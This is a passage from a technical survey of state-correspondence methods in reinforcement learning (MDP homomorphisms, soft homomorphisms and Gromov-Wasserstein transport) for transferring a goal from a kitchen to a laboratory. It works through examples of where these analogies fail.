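Van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues (2020), in *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms*, trained a neural network to find the map from recorded steps. The network gives each state a code z, and a second network predicts the change A(z, a) that action a makes to the code, so the predicted next code is z + A(z, a). Goal-conditioned bisimulation adds vectors in a similar way, but here the change can depend on the current state. The training loss penalises wrong predictions of the next code and of the reward.

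A network could satisfy the first requirement by giving every state the same code, as in the single-state laboratory. Rewards are too rare in many tasks to prevent this, so the researchers added a term to the loss that pushes the predicted next code away from the codes of randomly chosen states. They prove that if the loss reaches zero in a deterministic MDP, and the training data include every action in every state, the network has learned a homomorphism. They also explain that the loss won't quite reach zero, because a randomly chosen state is sometimes the true next state.

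After training, the agent can plan for a new goal without learning a new map. Someone supplies the goal state, and the planner assigns a reward of 1 to that state's code. This is possible because the map keeps most states separate, but such a map merges fewer states. The supplied goal is also a state in the agent's own setting, so this method doesn't by itself transfer a goal from another setting.

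Robots also have to choose among infinitely many actions, such as all the possible forces on a joint. The lifting formula then fails because it divides by the number of matching actions, which may be infinite. Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, require that for any set of actions in the image, the lifted policy give the actions that map into the set the same total probability as the image policy gives the set itself. They prove that such a lifted policy exists under mild assumptions. They also prove that every policy has the same value in the image as its lifted version has in the original. Their algorithm learns the map and the policy together, and it outperformed strong alternatives on simulated control tasks in which the agent sees only pixels. However, it learns both from the task's rewards,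 which the household robot would not have.

### Weaker conditions

Recent work has mostly tried to relax the definition. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proved bounds for maps whose image is not itself an MDP. In *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) consider exact preservation of rewards and probabilities too restrictive for many practical uses. They compare the original and merged problems for each policy, and require each merged state's reward to be a weighted average of the original rewards, with a matching condition on the probabilities. Each merged state's value is then the same weighted average of the original values. If these conditions can be met for every policy, the best policies in the two problems correspond.

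This helps an agent that knows the rewards in the fuller setting and wants to simplify it. It is less help to a robot that knows only the kitchen reward, because an average of 0.4 for the cupboard doesn't determine the values of the shelf and the cabinet.

*Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) gives an example in which the missing reward does no harm. The agent sees each state only after a delay, so it must remember the last state it saw and its actions since. With 25 states, four actions and a delay of five steps, there are 25 × 4⁵ = 25,600 possible memories. The method merges memories that imply the same beliefs about the present state. If the environment is deterministic, at most 25 merged states remain, and the best policy for them is still best after lifting. This merger is valid for any reward because the reward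 depends only on the true present state and the action. In a random environment, beliefs rarely match exactly, so the method merges memories that imply similar beliefs and uses the 2004 bound to limit the loss.

A homomorphism also matches actions one step at a time, which is awkward for the locked cabinet. The robot opens the kitchen cupboard with one push, but in the laboratory it has to fetch the key, turn it and then push. In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) allow one step in the simpler MDP to correspond to a whole skill in the fuller one. The skill must reproduce the step with high probability and without taking too long. They prove that any good enough policy for the simpler MDP then translates into a near-optimal policy for the fuller one.

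Their algorithm learns the skills by practice and can correct rewards in the simpler MDP that are too optimistic. But it takes the state map as given and needs rewards from the fuller setting to make those corrections. In the laboratory, it could help the robot learn to unlock the cabinet, but the owner would still decide what belongs inside.

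## What if one situation resembles several others?

A homomorphism matches each laboratory place to exactly one kitchen place, which is awkward when a laboratory place falls between two kitchen places. Suppose the laboratory has an unheated storeroom that is warmer than a fridge but cooler than a cupboard. The robot would overrate the storeroom if it used the fridge's value of 1 and underrate it if it used the cupboard's value of 0.4. It could instead count the storeroom as 60% fridge and 40% cupboard, which gives a value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76.

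A soft homomorphism maps each target state to a probability distribution over source states. In *Transfer via Soft Homomorphisms*, Sorg and Singh (2009) worked out when this weighted match transfers values correctly, and how wrong the values can be when it doesn't.

### Conditions on the weights

Let f_s(x) be the weight that target state s gives to source state x. The weights for each s are at least 0 and add up to 1. To keep things simple, Sorg and Singh match every action with itself, so only the states need a map. For every target state s, action a and source state y, a soft homomorphism must satisfy

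R(s, a) = Σ f_s(x) R′(x, a),

Σ f_s(x) P′(x, a, y) = Σ P(s, a, s′) f_s′(y),

where x runs over the source states and s′ over the target states. R and P are the rewards and transition probabilities of the target, and R′ and P′ are those of the source.

The first condition requires the reward in the target to be the weighted average of the matching rewards in the source. The second requires the predicted distribution over kitchen states to be the same whether the robot translates its laboratory state into kitchen states and then acts in the kitchen, or acts in the laboratory and then translates the result. If every weight is 0 or 1, these become the conditions for an ordinary homomorphism.

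The lifted value of an action is the weighted average of its best values in the source:

Q̂(s, a) = Σ f_s(x) Q′*(x, a).

Sorg and Singh give an example in which this average is exactly right, although no ordinary homomorphism exists. An agent has two actions, solid and dashed, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. In the source, one path leads to state F, where the choice of action determines the outcome, and another leads to state I, where the choice makes no difference. In the target, a single path leads from state A to state B.

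| State | Chance that solid reaches the goal | Chance that dashed reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| F (source) | 1 | 0 |
| I (source) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B (target) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

No source state has an action with an expected reward of 0.8, so B has no single partner. But B behaves exactly like a mixture of 0.6 F and 0.4 I, since the expected rewards of its two actions are 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. State A, one step earlier, gets the same weights on the two source states that lead to F and I. Without discounting, those states are worth 1 and 0.5, so the lifted value of A is 0.8. This matches its true value, because the agent can move to B and choose solid.

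### Why the average is optimistic

In general, the lifted value can be too high but never too low. Sorg and Singh prove that

Q*(s, a) ≤ Q̂(s, a) ≤ Q*(s, a) + K/(1 − γ).

K is the largest product, over all target states and numbers of remaining steps, of two quantities. The first is the probability that the target state does not map to its most likely source state. The second is the gap between the highest and lowest action values among all the source states it might map to. K is zero for an ordinary homomorphism and small if every target state maps to one source state with high probability.

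The error comes from a single step in the calculation. When the agent reaches a target state s′, it has to choose one action b, so the best it can do is

max over b of Σ f_s′(x) Q′(x, b).

The source values were worked out for an agent that knows which source state it is in, so the lifted value uses

Σ f_s′(x) · (max over b of Q′(x, b)).

The second quantity is at least as large as the first, because it allows a different action for each analogue. The robot plans as though it will learn which analogue applies before it acts.

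If all the analogues of a state share a best action, that action achieves both maxima, so the two quantities are equal. When this holds for every target state, the lifted values satisfy the same one-step equation as the true best values. For γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the error is zero. In the example above, solid is best in F and ties for best in I. Sorg and Singh expect many tasks to come close to this condition, because states that behave alike often call for the same action.

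In a small counterexample, a kitchen has one door that opens only when pushed and another that opens only when pulled. The laboratory has a single door that staff latch on one side or the other at random, so half the time it opens only when pushed and the other half only when pulled. The robot gets one try at a door and a reward of 1 if it opens.

| Door | Value of pushing | Value of pulling |
|---|---|---|
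| First kitchen door | 1 | 0 |
| Second kitchen door | 0 | 1 |
| Laboratory door | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The laboratory door is an exact half-and-half mixture of the kitchen doors, and its lifted values are correct, but the mistake appears one step earlier. Suppose the kitchen has two starting places, one leading to each door, and the laboratory's starting place is an equal mixture of the two. From any of the three starting places, the robot can instead go to a drawer, where it is certain to get 0.8.

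With γ = 0.9, going to the door is worth 0.9 from either kitchen starting place, because the robot knows how to open the door it will find. The lifted value in the laboratory is therefore also 0.9, but the true value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The drawer is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in both settings. In the laboratory, the robot therefore picks the door and loses 0.72 − 0.45 = 0.27, although both conditions hold exactly. Checking only the starting places wouldn't reveal the problem, because going to the door is the best action from both kitchen starting places.

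Here K is 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, so the theorem allows an error of 5, even though nothing in the example is worth more than 1.

Sorg and Singh also prove that the value of any fixed sequence of actions carries over exactly, because a fixed sequence leaves nothing to decide along the way. For example, "Go to the door and push" is worth 0.9 from one kitchen starting place and 0 from the other, which averages to the correct value of 0.45.

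A robot that receives its goal by analogy might avoid this problem by transferring the rewards but not the kitchen's action values. The averaged reward for pushing or pulling the laboratory door is 0.5. If the robot plans with that reward and the laboratory's own transition probabilities, it values the door at 0.45 and goes to the drawer. De Blanc's stochastic map between an agent's old and new models also averages utilities this way. The drawback is that the robot must know how the laboratory works and solve the new task from the beginning, which is the work that lifting was supposed to save.

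Averaging the goal still relies on the assumption that a mixed situation should have an intermediate value. This is reasonable for the storeroom if milk keeps for fewer days there than in a fridge. It is less reasonable if milk must stay below a certain temperature to be safe, because the storeroom may then have no value.

### Finding the weights

Soni and Singh, in *Using Homomorphisms to Transfer Options across Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains*, represented maps by relationships between the state variables of two tasks. According to Sorg and Singh, methods of that time either needed hand-coded knowledge or had to list and test every map in a small set of candidates. Allowing fractional weights replaces this exhaustive testing with a much easier kind of search.

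Both conditions are linear in the weights. An algorithm can therefore minimize the sum of the squared violations, subject to the weights being non-negative and adding up to 1. This is a convex quadratic program, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. If a soft homomorphism exists, a solver will find one in time polynomial in the sizes of the two tasks. If none exists, the solver returns the weights with the smallest sum, which Sorg and Singh call an approximate soft homomorphism.

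They tested this on binary counters. The agent can raise or lower a number by one, each attempt works 80% of the time, and the reward depends only on whether the last three bits are all 0. The source was a 3-bit counter with 8 states, and the targets had up to 16 bits, or 65,536 states. Each state had an arbitrary label, so the program couldn't read off the bits. It found the correct map for every problem it solved, and the largest took only minutes even though they required choosing 524,288 weights. But because an exact ordinary homomorphism existed in every case and was the only solution, the test shows that the relaxed search can recover a hard map but doesn't show that soft maps are useful.

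The quadratic program needs complete models of both tasks. A second algorithm needs a model only of the source and learns the weights from experience in the target, adjusting them slightly after each step. Its source task was a grid with a fixed goal in the middle. In the target task, a cat chased a randomly moving mouse around a continuous square, observing only the mouse's distance in each direction. A simple formula with three adjustable numbers per grid cell gave each cell's weight as a function of these distances.

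The cat moved at random while it learned the map. Sorg and Singh periodically froze the weights and measured how well the lifted policy caught mice. On average over 20 runs of about four million steps, the best lifted policies performed nearly as well as an approximately optimal one. This test is more convincing because the goal moves in only one of the tasks and their observations have nothing in common. Sorg and Singh present it as a proof of concept and do not claim that the method learns efficiently.

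Both algorithms fit the weights to the target's rewards, which the household robot doesn't have. If the robot fits the weights using the second condition alone, it can swap the fridge with an oven that opens and closes in the same way. This can also happen with an ordinary map, but fractional weights add a new problem. Suppose the laboratory has a drying oven as well as the cold store. If the right pairing and the swapped one both satisfy the second condition, so does any weighted average of them, because the condition is linear.

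A solver may therefore return the half-and-half blend. If putting milk in the fridge is worth 1 and putting it in the oven is worth 0, the blend values both laboratory places at 0.5, so the robot has no reason to prefer the cold store. An ordinary map might have given the robot the wrong goal, but it would have been a definite goal that the owner could notice and correct.

Such a blend can't do this damage when the rewards are available, because the swapped map would fail the first condition. Sorg and Singh suggest replacing the reward with other features of the task, as Wolfe and Barto did for ordinary homomorphisms. Including temperature among those features would rule out the swap, but someone would have to think of including it.

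### Where the idea went

The follow-up closest to giving a goal by example is *Apprenticeship learning via soft local homomorphisms* (Boularias and Chaib-Draa, 2010), which considers a robot that learns from an expert who has demonstrated only a small part of a large task. The robot uses soft homomorphisms to extend the expert's policy to states the expert never visited. It can follow the extended policy directly, or use it to estimate how often the expert would encounter each feature of the task, which is an input to a program that infers the expert's reward. The method learned good policies from a small number of demonstrations. However, the source and target here are parts of the same task, so they are more likely to match closely than a kitchen and a laboratory are.

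Since then, soft maps have been used more to simplify a single problem than to move between two. In *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Precup and Pineau (2014) compress a large model into one with a few representative states. They use one table of probabilities for moving from each original state to the representative states, and another for moving back. If moving to a representative state and then back reproduces the original transitions, taking the two steps in the opposite order gives a small model of the same task, and the first table is a soft homomorphism.

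They also replace K with something easier to compute. When the compression is exact, their limit on the error is

σ · (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)²,

where σ is the largest probability, for any state, of not mapping to its most likely representative. The convenience is expensive. For the laboratory door, this limit is 50, compared with 5 from the original theorem and an actual error of 0.45. The algorithm itself did well on difficult control problems, including balancing poles and scheduling HIV drugs.

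Sorg and Singh left soft matches between actions for future work. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, gives both states and actions fractional weights and lets the agent adjust how coarse the match is. The agent starts with a coarse version of the task and refines it once the error from incomplete learning falls to the size of the error from the simplification. In three small tasks, Rosas measured how much of the original detail, as a share of all state-action pairs, remained when the agent first reached optimal performance.

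| Task | Ordinary homomorphism | Adaptive soft abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through four rooms | 95% | 32% |
| Picking up and dropping off a taxi passenger | 33% | 16% |
| Fetching a key to open a door | 20% | 13% |

The figures for the soft method are effective sizes, calculated from the information the weights retain. Rosas points out that the two methods don't meet the same standard, because an ordinary homomorphism preserves all the values, while the soft version may get some wrong as long as it preserves the best policy. Those values could matter if the owner later changed the goal.

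Liu and Li (2026) find the same optimism using a different definition. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* describes a policy by its occupancy, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Their maps turn every achievable occupancy in one problem into an achievable occupancy in another. For a class of invertible maps, they prove that the best value in the new problem is at least as high as in the original. The two values are equal exactly when some best solution of the new problem maps back to the original without negative occupancies.

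The doors show why such a gap arises. Every laboratory behaviour has a counterpart in the kitchen, but pushing one kitchen door and pulling the other has no counterpart in the laboratory. If the best kitchen behaviour has no laboratory counterpart, behaviour transferred from the laboratory can't achieve its value. Liu and Li also give a four-state example with no gap. Their map splits the problem into two independent halves, whose values of 0.44 and 0.27 add up to the original's 0.71.

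Some recent methods for transfer between tasks still give each target state a single partner. *Learning to Undo* (2026) assumes the two tasks differ only in how the agent observes them, and learns a map that undoes this difference. *ASPECT* replaces each object in the target with one source object that behaves the same way, so every target state has exactly one ideal counterpart. A single partner avoids the optimism of averaging, but a robot using either method would have to treat the storeroom as only a fridge or only a cupboard.

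## Can a correspondence be found from distances alone?

Most methods for finding a map between two settings need information a robot in a new room may lack, such as written descriptions, a model with rewards, or features that mean the same thing in both places. But the robot can nearly always measure the distances between objects. If the fridge is one metre from the worktop and the cold store is one metre from the bench, that is some evidence for matching the two pairs. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving weight from one arrangement to another as efficiently as possible, can combine many such comparisons into a correspondence.

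### Couplings

Each place has a weight, such as the share of items it holds, and the weights in each setting add up to 1. A *coupling* is a table of how much of each target place's weight is matched to each source place. Each row adds up to the weight of its target place, and each column adds up to the weight of its source place.

| Laboratory place | Fridge (4 °C) | Cupboard (20 °C) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
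| Cold store (4 °C) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Unheated storeroom (12 °C) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Open shelf (20 °C) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Optimal transport chooses the coupling with the lowest total cost, given a cost for matching each laboratory place with each kitchen place. Here the cost is the difference in temperature. Only the storeroom's matches have a nonzero cost, 8 degrees with a combined weight of 0.2, so the total is 1.6, and no other coupling has a lower total. When the cost is a distance, the lowest total is the Wasserstein distance, which bisimulation also uses.

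The rows work like the weights of a soft homomorphism, so the storeroom again gets a value between those of the fridge and the cupboard. Unlike in a soft homomorphism, each column must also sum to the weight of its kitchen place.

The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that changing the cost function changes the best coupling even if the weights stay the same. The cost function therefore reflects the designer's opinion about what resembles what. Sometimes there is no sensible cost function. For example, if one robot's state has three numbers and another's has five, subtracting one state from the other is meaningless.

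### Comparing distances within each setting

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which Mémoli described in 2011, avoids this problem by comparing distances in the laboratory with distances in the kitchen. Let d_L be the distance between two laboratory places, d_K the distance between two kitchen places, and u(x, y) the weight that a coupling gives to matching laboratory place x with kitchen place y. Then

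GW² = the minimum, over all couplings u, of Σ |d_L(x, x′) − d_K(y, y′)|² u(x, y) u(x′, y′),

where x and x′ run over the laboratory places, and y and y′ over the kitchen places. Each term takes two matches at once and adds a penalty if x and x′ are closer together or further apart than y and y′.

Suppose the kitchen has a fridge, a worktop and an oven in a row, at 0, 1 and 2 metres. The laboratory has a cold store, a bench and a drying oven at the same positions, and every place has a weight of 1/3. Matching the places in order gives zero distortion because all the distances agree. Matching them in reverse, so that the cold store goes with the oven and the drying oven with the fridge, also gives zero distortion, because the two ends are still two metres apart and each is still one metre from the middle. If the robot uses the reversed match, the goal of putting milk in the fridge becomes the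 goal of putting it in the drying oven.

Now move both ovens to position 3.

| Laboratory places | Distance between them | Distance between their partners, in order | Distance between their partners, in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold store and bench | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bench and drying oven | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cold store and drying oven | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In reverse, two of the distances are off by 1. The formula counts each pair twice, once in each order, and multiplies by two weights of 1/3, so the squared error is 2 × (1 + 1) × 1/9 = 4/9. The right match now has the lower error, but only because of where the ovens stand. If the builders had put the drying oven at 0, the bench at 1 and the cold store at 3, the wrong match would have had a squared error of 0 and the right one 4/9.

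With even spacing, a half-and-half blend of the two perfect matches has a mismatch of 8/9, because it matches the cold store with two kitchen places that are two metres apart. The two perfect matches are therefore separate minima, with worse matches between them. Tajmir Riahi and Dao Duc (2025), in *The Joint Gromov Wasserstein Objective for Multiple Object Matching*, describe this lack of convexity as a main obstacle to computing the distance. Their solver, like many others, starts from a table that spreads the weight evenly, and it favours spread-out tables as it runs. In the evenly spaced rooms, neither the distances nor the starting table favours one direction, so apart from rounding errors such a solver must treat both ends alike. The robot would then value the cold store and the drying oven equally.

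### A walker that imitates a cheetah

In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) used the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to let one simulated body imitate another. Their method, Gromov-Wasserstein imitation learning (GWIL), needs one expert demonstration but no matched examples and no reward from the target setting, so it is a natural candidate for the household robot.

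Here the points to be matched are state-action pairs, each weighted by the policy's occupancy measure, which is its discounted count of visits to that pair. In practice, a single recorded run of T steps is used in place of the occupancy measure, and each step gets a weight of 1/T. The distance between two steps is the Euclidean distance between their vectors, measured separately for each body.

The agent acts for one episode, and the program finds the best coupling u* between the agent's steps and the expert's. It then gives each agent step z the pseudo-reward

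r(z) = −(1/ρ(z)) Σ |d_E(e, e′) − d_A(z, z′)|² u*(e, z) u*(e′, z′),

where e and e′ run over the expert's steps, z′ runs over the agent's steps, and ρ(z) is the weight of z. In the average over all the agent's steps, each r(z) is multiplied by ρ(z), which cancels the fraction and leaves −GW². An agent that maximises the pseudo-reward therefore minimises its Gromov-Wasserstein distance from the expert. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy after each episode.

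Fickinger and colleagues prove a guarantee for settings related by isometries, which are maps that preserve all distances. If one isometry for states and one for actions turn the expert's task into the agent's, with the same rewards, transition probabilities and starting probabilities, then carrying the expert's optimal behaviour across gives the agent an optimal policy at distance zero from the expert. Any other policy that minimises the distance must also be at distance zero, so an isometry relates its steps to those of the optimal policy, but this isometry doesn't have to preserve rewards. The theorem therefore guarantees an optimal policy only up to an isometry, and in the evenly spaced rooms an agent that minimises the distance could still put the milk in the drying oven.

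In the first experiment, the expert crossed a maze and the agent faced its mirror image. The agent found an optimal route, as the researchers expected, because in this maze every isometric copy of an optimal policy is also optimal. In the second, an agent controlling a cart learned to swing a pole upright by imitating an expert that controlled a pendulum. The theorem did not cover this test, because the pendulum's states and actions together take three numbers and the cart's take five.

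In the last experiment, a two-legged walker imitated a running cheetah. The walker learned to move either forward or backward, depending on the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Fickinger and colleagues show both gaits in pictures and videos but don't report how often each occurred.

The walker moves backward because of the goal it received, not because of poor optimisation. On five seeds in each of the three environments, the pseudo-reward rose quickly and consistently to its final level. Moving backward preserves the distances that the pseudo-reward measures, so more training would give the walker no incentive to turn round. The cheetah was rewarded for running forward, but the program discarded that direction when it reduced the demonstration to distances. The theorem makes assumptions about rewards, but the quantity that the agent minimises does not include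 them.

Fickinger and colleagues suggest running the method with several seeds to find an optimal policy. This works if somebody can recognise the right policy. For the walker this is easy, because the owner only has to watch two videos and choose. The choice supplies the one piece of information about the goal that the distances left out. With more symmetries, the owner would have to choose from more candidates.

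A reward from the target setting can also supply the missing information. In a further test that added a reward for reaching the end of the maze, GWIL did about as well as a learner that had a demonstration from its own maze.

### Anchors, features and time

The simplest repair is to tell the program some of the matches. Zhu and colleagues point to keypoint-guided transport, a 2022 method that uses known pairs as anchors. In the evenly spaced rooms, matching the cold store to the fridge rules out the reversal. Matching the bench to the worktop doesn't, because reversing the row leaves the middle place where it is. An anchor helps only if the unwanted symmetry would move it. On a floor plan, two anchors still allow a reflection in the line through them, and a third anchor off that line rules it out. Groupoids make it easier to describe a setting's own symmetries, or isotropy.

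A fused cost is the usual choice when the two settings share some features. It adds an ordinary transport cost C to the comparison of distances:

ω₁ Σ C(x, y) u(x, y) + ω₂ Σ |d_L(x, x′) − d_K(y, y′)|² u(x, y) u(x′, y′).

Let C be 1 if exactly one of the two places is cold, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the laboratory has its drying oven at 0, its bench at 1 and its cold store at 3. The wrong match has a distance term of 0 and a feature term of 2/3, because two of its three pairs match a cold place with a warm one. The right match has a distance term of 4/9 and a feature term of 0. It has the lower weighted total if (2/3)ω₁ is greater than (4/9)ω₂. The weight on features must therefore be more than two thirds of the weight on distances, but the two rooms don't determine the ratio of these weights.

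GWIL also ignores the order of the steps, so it may confuse taking milk out of the fridge with putting it in, which passes through the same positions in the opposite order. Zhu and colleagues describe two remedies from methods for agents whose states can be compared directly. TemporalOT compares short stretches of each run and matches step i of one run to step j of the other only if i and j are close, which assumes that both agents work at about the same pace. AILOT compares each state together with the state a fixed number of steps later, so the match depends on where the agent is heading. It isn't clear that either remedy would have helped the walker, since a body that moves steadily backward also goes through its positions in order.

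### Why some weight should stay unmatched

None of these repairs deals with the hazardous-waste drum, which has no counterpart in the kitchen. A coupling must match all the weight in both settings, so it has to match the drum with something.

Suppose the laboratory has a cold store, an open shelf, a waste bin and a hazardous-waste drum, each with weight 1/4, and the kitchen has a fridge, a cupboard and a bin, each with weight 1/3. If the cold store matches only the fridge, the shelf only the cupboard, and the waste bin only the kitchen bin, each kitchen place has a weight of 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 left over, which must be matched to the drum. The drum then counts as one third fridge, one third cupboard and one third bin. Its pulled-back value is (1 + 0.4 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.47, while the shelf's is 0.4, so the robot would choose the drum over the shelf as a place to put a mug.

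A place with no counterpart can also distort the matches between the others. Gong, Nietert and Goldfeld (2025), in *Robust Alignment via Partial Gromov-Wasserstein Distances*, point out that if two settings start out identical and we move a small fraction of the weight in one of them further and further away, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between them grows without limit.

Partial transport leaves a fraction ε of the weight in each setting unmatched. In the example, ε = 1/4 is enough to keep the three good matches and leave out the drum. Gong and colleagues prove that the partial distance is zero exactly when some isometry matches all but a fraction ε of the weight. They also show that the method gives no meaningful guarantee once ε reaches 1/3. Someone who tampers with a third of the weight in each setting can make any two settings agree on two thirds of their weight, and the partial distance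 ignores the rest. Their results are about estimating the distance and don't cover the reliability of the matches, which a transferred goal depends on.

Leaving weight out can also let a false match have zero distance mismatch. In the two rooms with places at 0, 1 and 3, the reversal had a mismatch of 4/9. With ε = 1/3, the program may drop both ovens and match the cold store with the worktop and the bench with the fridge. The two remaining places in each room are one metre apart, so the mismatch is zero, and the milk ends up on the bench. The uneven spacing had ruled out such mistakes only because the program had to match all three places.

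A designer can penalize unmatched weight instead of fixing its amount. *Fused Partial Gromov-Wasserstein for Structured Objects* (2025) combines such a penalty, λ, with the fused cost. In effect, including two matches together improves the objective only if their combined mismatch is below 2λ. *Entropic Partial Optimal Transport and Partial Gromov--Wasserstein Distance between Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) restates a theorem by Bai and colleagues that the version without features is a metric if settings with the same internal distances and weights are treated as identical. Gong and colleagues' version isn't a metric, because unmatched fractions add up when one match follows another.

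Unbalanced transport allows the row and column totals to differ from the original weights but penalizes the difference. According to the 2025 paper on fused transport, the usual solvers for unbalanced transport assign a small amount of weight to points that should have no partner.

Matching methods can send much of the weight to points that have no counterpart. Tajmir Riahi and Dao Duc matched 200 points on a noisy spiral with a target of 200 points from a similar spiral and 100 stray points. Two existing partial methods each sent 49% of the weight to the stray points, and an unbalanced method sent 33%. Spreading the weight evenly over the target would have sent a third of it there, so by this measure none of the three did better than chance. Their new method sent 0.9%. It adds a dummy point to absorb the leftover weight, so the user has to specify how much will be left over. One of the methods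 that sent 49% minimises an equivalent quantity, so at least part of the improvement comes from the solver.

For goal transfer, it is hard to know in advance how much weight to match. Zhu and colleagues conclude that matching all of it is often the wrong model for real data, but that nobody has a principled way to choose how much to match. Relaxing the requirement to match all the weight doesn't always help. Zhu and colleagues report that when Rupf and colleagues (2025) used transport to align an agent's expected states with a list of goals from one rough demonstration, the unbalanced version gave no significant gain.

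### Transferring preferences instead of movements

Recent methods use couplings to transfer people's judgements. In preference-based learning, a person looks at two recorded runs and says which is better, and the program learns a reward from many such choices. *PEARL* (2023) uses the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to match runs from two tasks that share an action space. If two target runs match source runs that a person has already compared, the method applies that preference to the target runs.

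*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest recent results. (This is not the Wang who studied incorrect symmetries.) One network turns each run into a short code, and a second encodes the difference between the two runs in a pair. The method then uses the Gromov-Wasserstein distance to match pairs from the target task with pairs that people have judged in the source tasks.

The program labels each target pair by a weighted vote. If 70% of the pair's matched weight comes from source pairs in which people preferred the first run, the program labels the first run as better, with a confidence of 0.7. It then multiplies this confidence by a factor that falls towards zero as the pair's resemblance to the source data decreases. Every target pair still gets a match, but a pair without a real counterpart has little influence on the reward.

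Wang and colleagues collected 100 human judgements for each source task and none for the target. They trained policies in simulation and tested them on a real robot arm, with ten attempts at each task.

| Task | PrefO2O | PEARL |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking one cube on another | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Picking up an object and placing it in a container | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

In simulation, moving to a different robot lowered PrefO2O's performance by only 5 to 15 percentage points, while PEARL's labels became far less accurate. The comparison puts PEARL at a disadvantage, because it wasn't designed for robots with different numbers of sensors and joints. Its missing inputs had to be filled with zeros.

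These results depend on more than distances, because PrefO2O also carries over the network that encodes runs and a reward model trained on the source tasks. Matching raw runs instead of their learned encodings hurt performance more consistently than any other change.

Distances between pairs can also fail to determine which run is better. Swapping the two runs in every pair changes the sign of each difference and reverses every preference, but the distances between the differences stay the same. A perfectly balanced set of pairs could therefore match its own reversal, much like the evenly spaced rooms. The transferred labels were accurate in practice, perhaps because real sets of pairs are never perfectly balanced.

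Wang and colleagues assume that the source and target tasks are related, and leave open what to do when a preference depends on behaviour that no source task contains. The household robot has this problem with solvents, because its owner may have made hundreds of choices about milk and mugs in the kitchen without ever having to decide whether to lock something flammable away.

Zhu and colleagues recommend the Gromov-Wasserstein distance only when no sensible cost function exists between the two settings. Otherwise, they find it simpler and usually more stable to use ordinary transport on a shared set of features. Even ordinary transport may be unnecessary for some tasks. They cite a 2026 study by Dong and colleagues in which simple rewards for being close to the demonstration matched transport-based rewards on a broad set of benchmarks. Some of the success of couplings may therefore be due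 to good features.

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance can still show that an analogy is bad. *TERRA* (2026) measures the distance between two state-action pairs by how much their outcomes and rewards differ. It proves that, under certain conditions on the map, the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between two settings is at most twice the worst error of the best structure-preserving map. If the distance is 0.5, every such map has an error of at least 0.25 somewhere. The household robot doesn't know the laboratory's rewards, but it could apply the test to outcomes alone and reject the analogy if the distance is large. A small distance is much weaker evidence that the analogy is good, since the milk can still end up in the drying oven even though the distance between the evenly spaced rooms is zero.

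## What should the agent aim for where the analogy gives no answer?

Partial transport can leave the hazardous-waste drum unmatched, which is better than a false match but doesn't tell the robot what to do with the drum. Suppose the robot is holding a bottle of used solvent and the drum is the nearest container. The pullback gives the drum no value, because the drum is outside the domain of f. The robot will do something whether or not its designer has planned for this case. The designer could have it stop, calculate bounds on the missing value, describe the two rooms differently so that the drum gets a counterpart, or ask somebody.

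### Stopping where the map stops

In reinforcement learning, an option is a skill that takes several steps, defined by the states where it can start, a policy, and a probability of stopping in each state. In *Relativized Options* (2003), Ravindran and Barto combined options with partial homomorphisms, which must preserve rewards and transition probabilities only within the option's domain. They call the result a relativized option because the agent can use it in many places without a fixed frame of reference.

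Ravindran and Barto's example is a gridworld with five similar rooms off a central corridor. The agent has to collect an object from each room and return to the corridor. No useful homomorphism simplifies the whole task, but each room is a rotated or reflected copy of one small MDP in which the agent fetches an object and leaves. "East" in the small MDP becomes west in room 3 and north in room 5. The skill ends when the agent leaves the room, whether or not it has the object.

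The agent isn't told which of eight rotations and reflections fits each room, so it first gives each a probability of 1/8. After every step, it multiplies each probability by the chance that the small MDP gives to that step under that transformation, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In room 5, it was certain of the correct quarter turn by the tenth update. On average over 100 runs at each of several levels of randomness, with up to 70% of moves going in an unintended direction, the agent learned about as fast as one that knew the right transformations from the start. An agent without the skill didn't begin to improve until after 30,000 iterations.

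Ravindran and Barto point out that nothing in this environment is catastrophic, so the agent can quickly recover from a wrong first guess. In a laboratory, a wrong first guess could cause a spill.

Rescaling also makes the household robot settle on the least bad candidate transformation even in a room that none of them fits, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The number it divides by when rescaling is the probability of the latest step under all the candidates together. If this number stays lower than ordinary randomness would explain, the robot has probably left the region where its analogy holds.

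The agent also needs a value for stopping at the border. Suppose the skill earns 1 for the object and loses 0.1 per step, and that fetching the object and leaving takes 20 steps, while leaving at once takes three. Fetching is worth 1 − 2 = −1 and leaving at once is worth −0.3, so an agent that counts everything beyond the door as 0 will leave without the object. In the five-room task, a higher-level policy takes over at the door and learns from the rewards of the whole task. The household robot has no such policy, so it has to hand control to a person and be able to wait safely, which it can't do if the bottle is leaking.

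### Putting limits on the missing value

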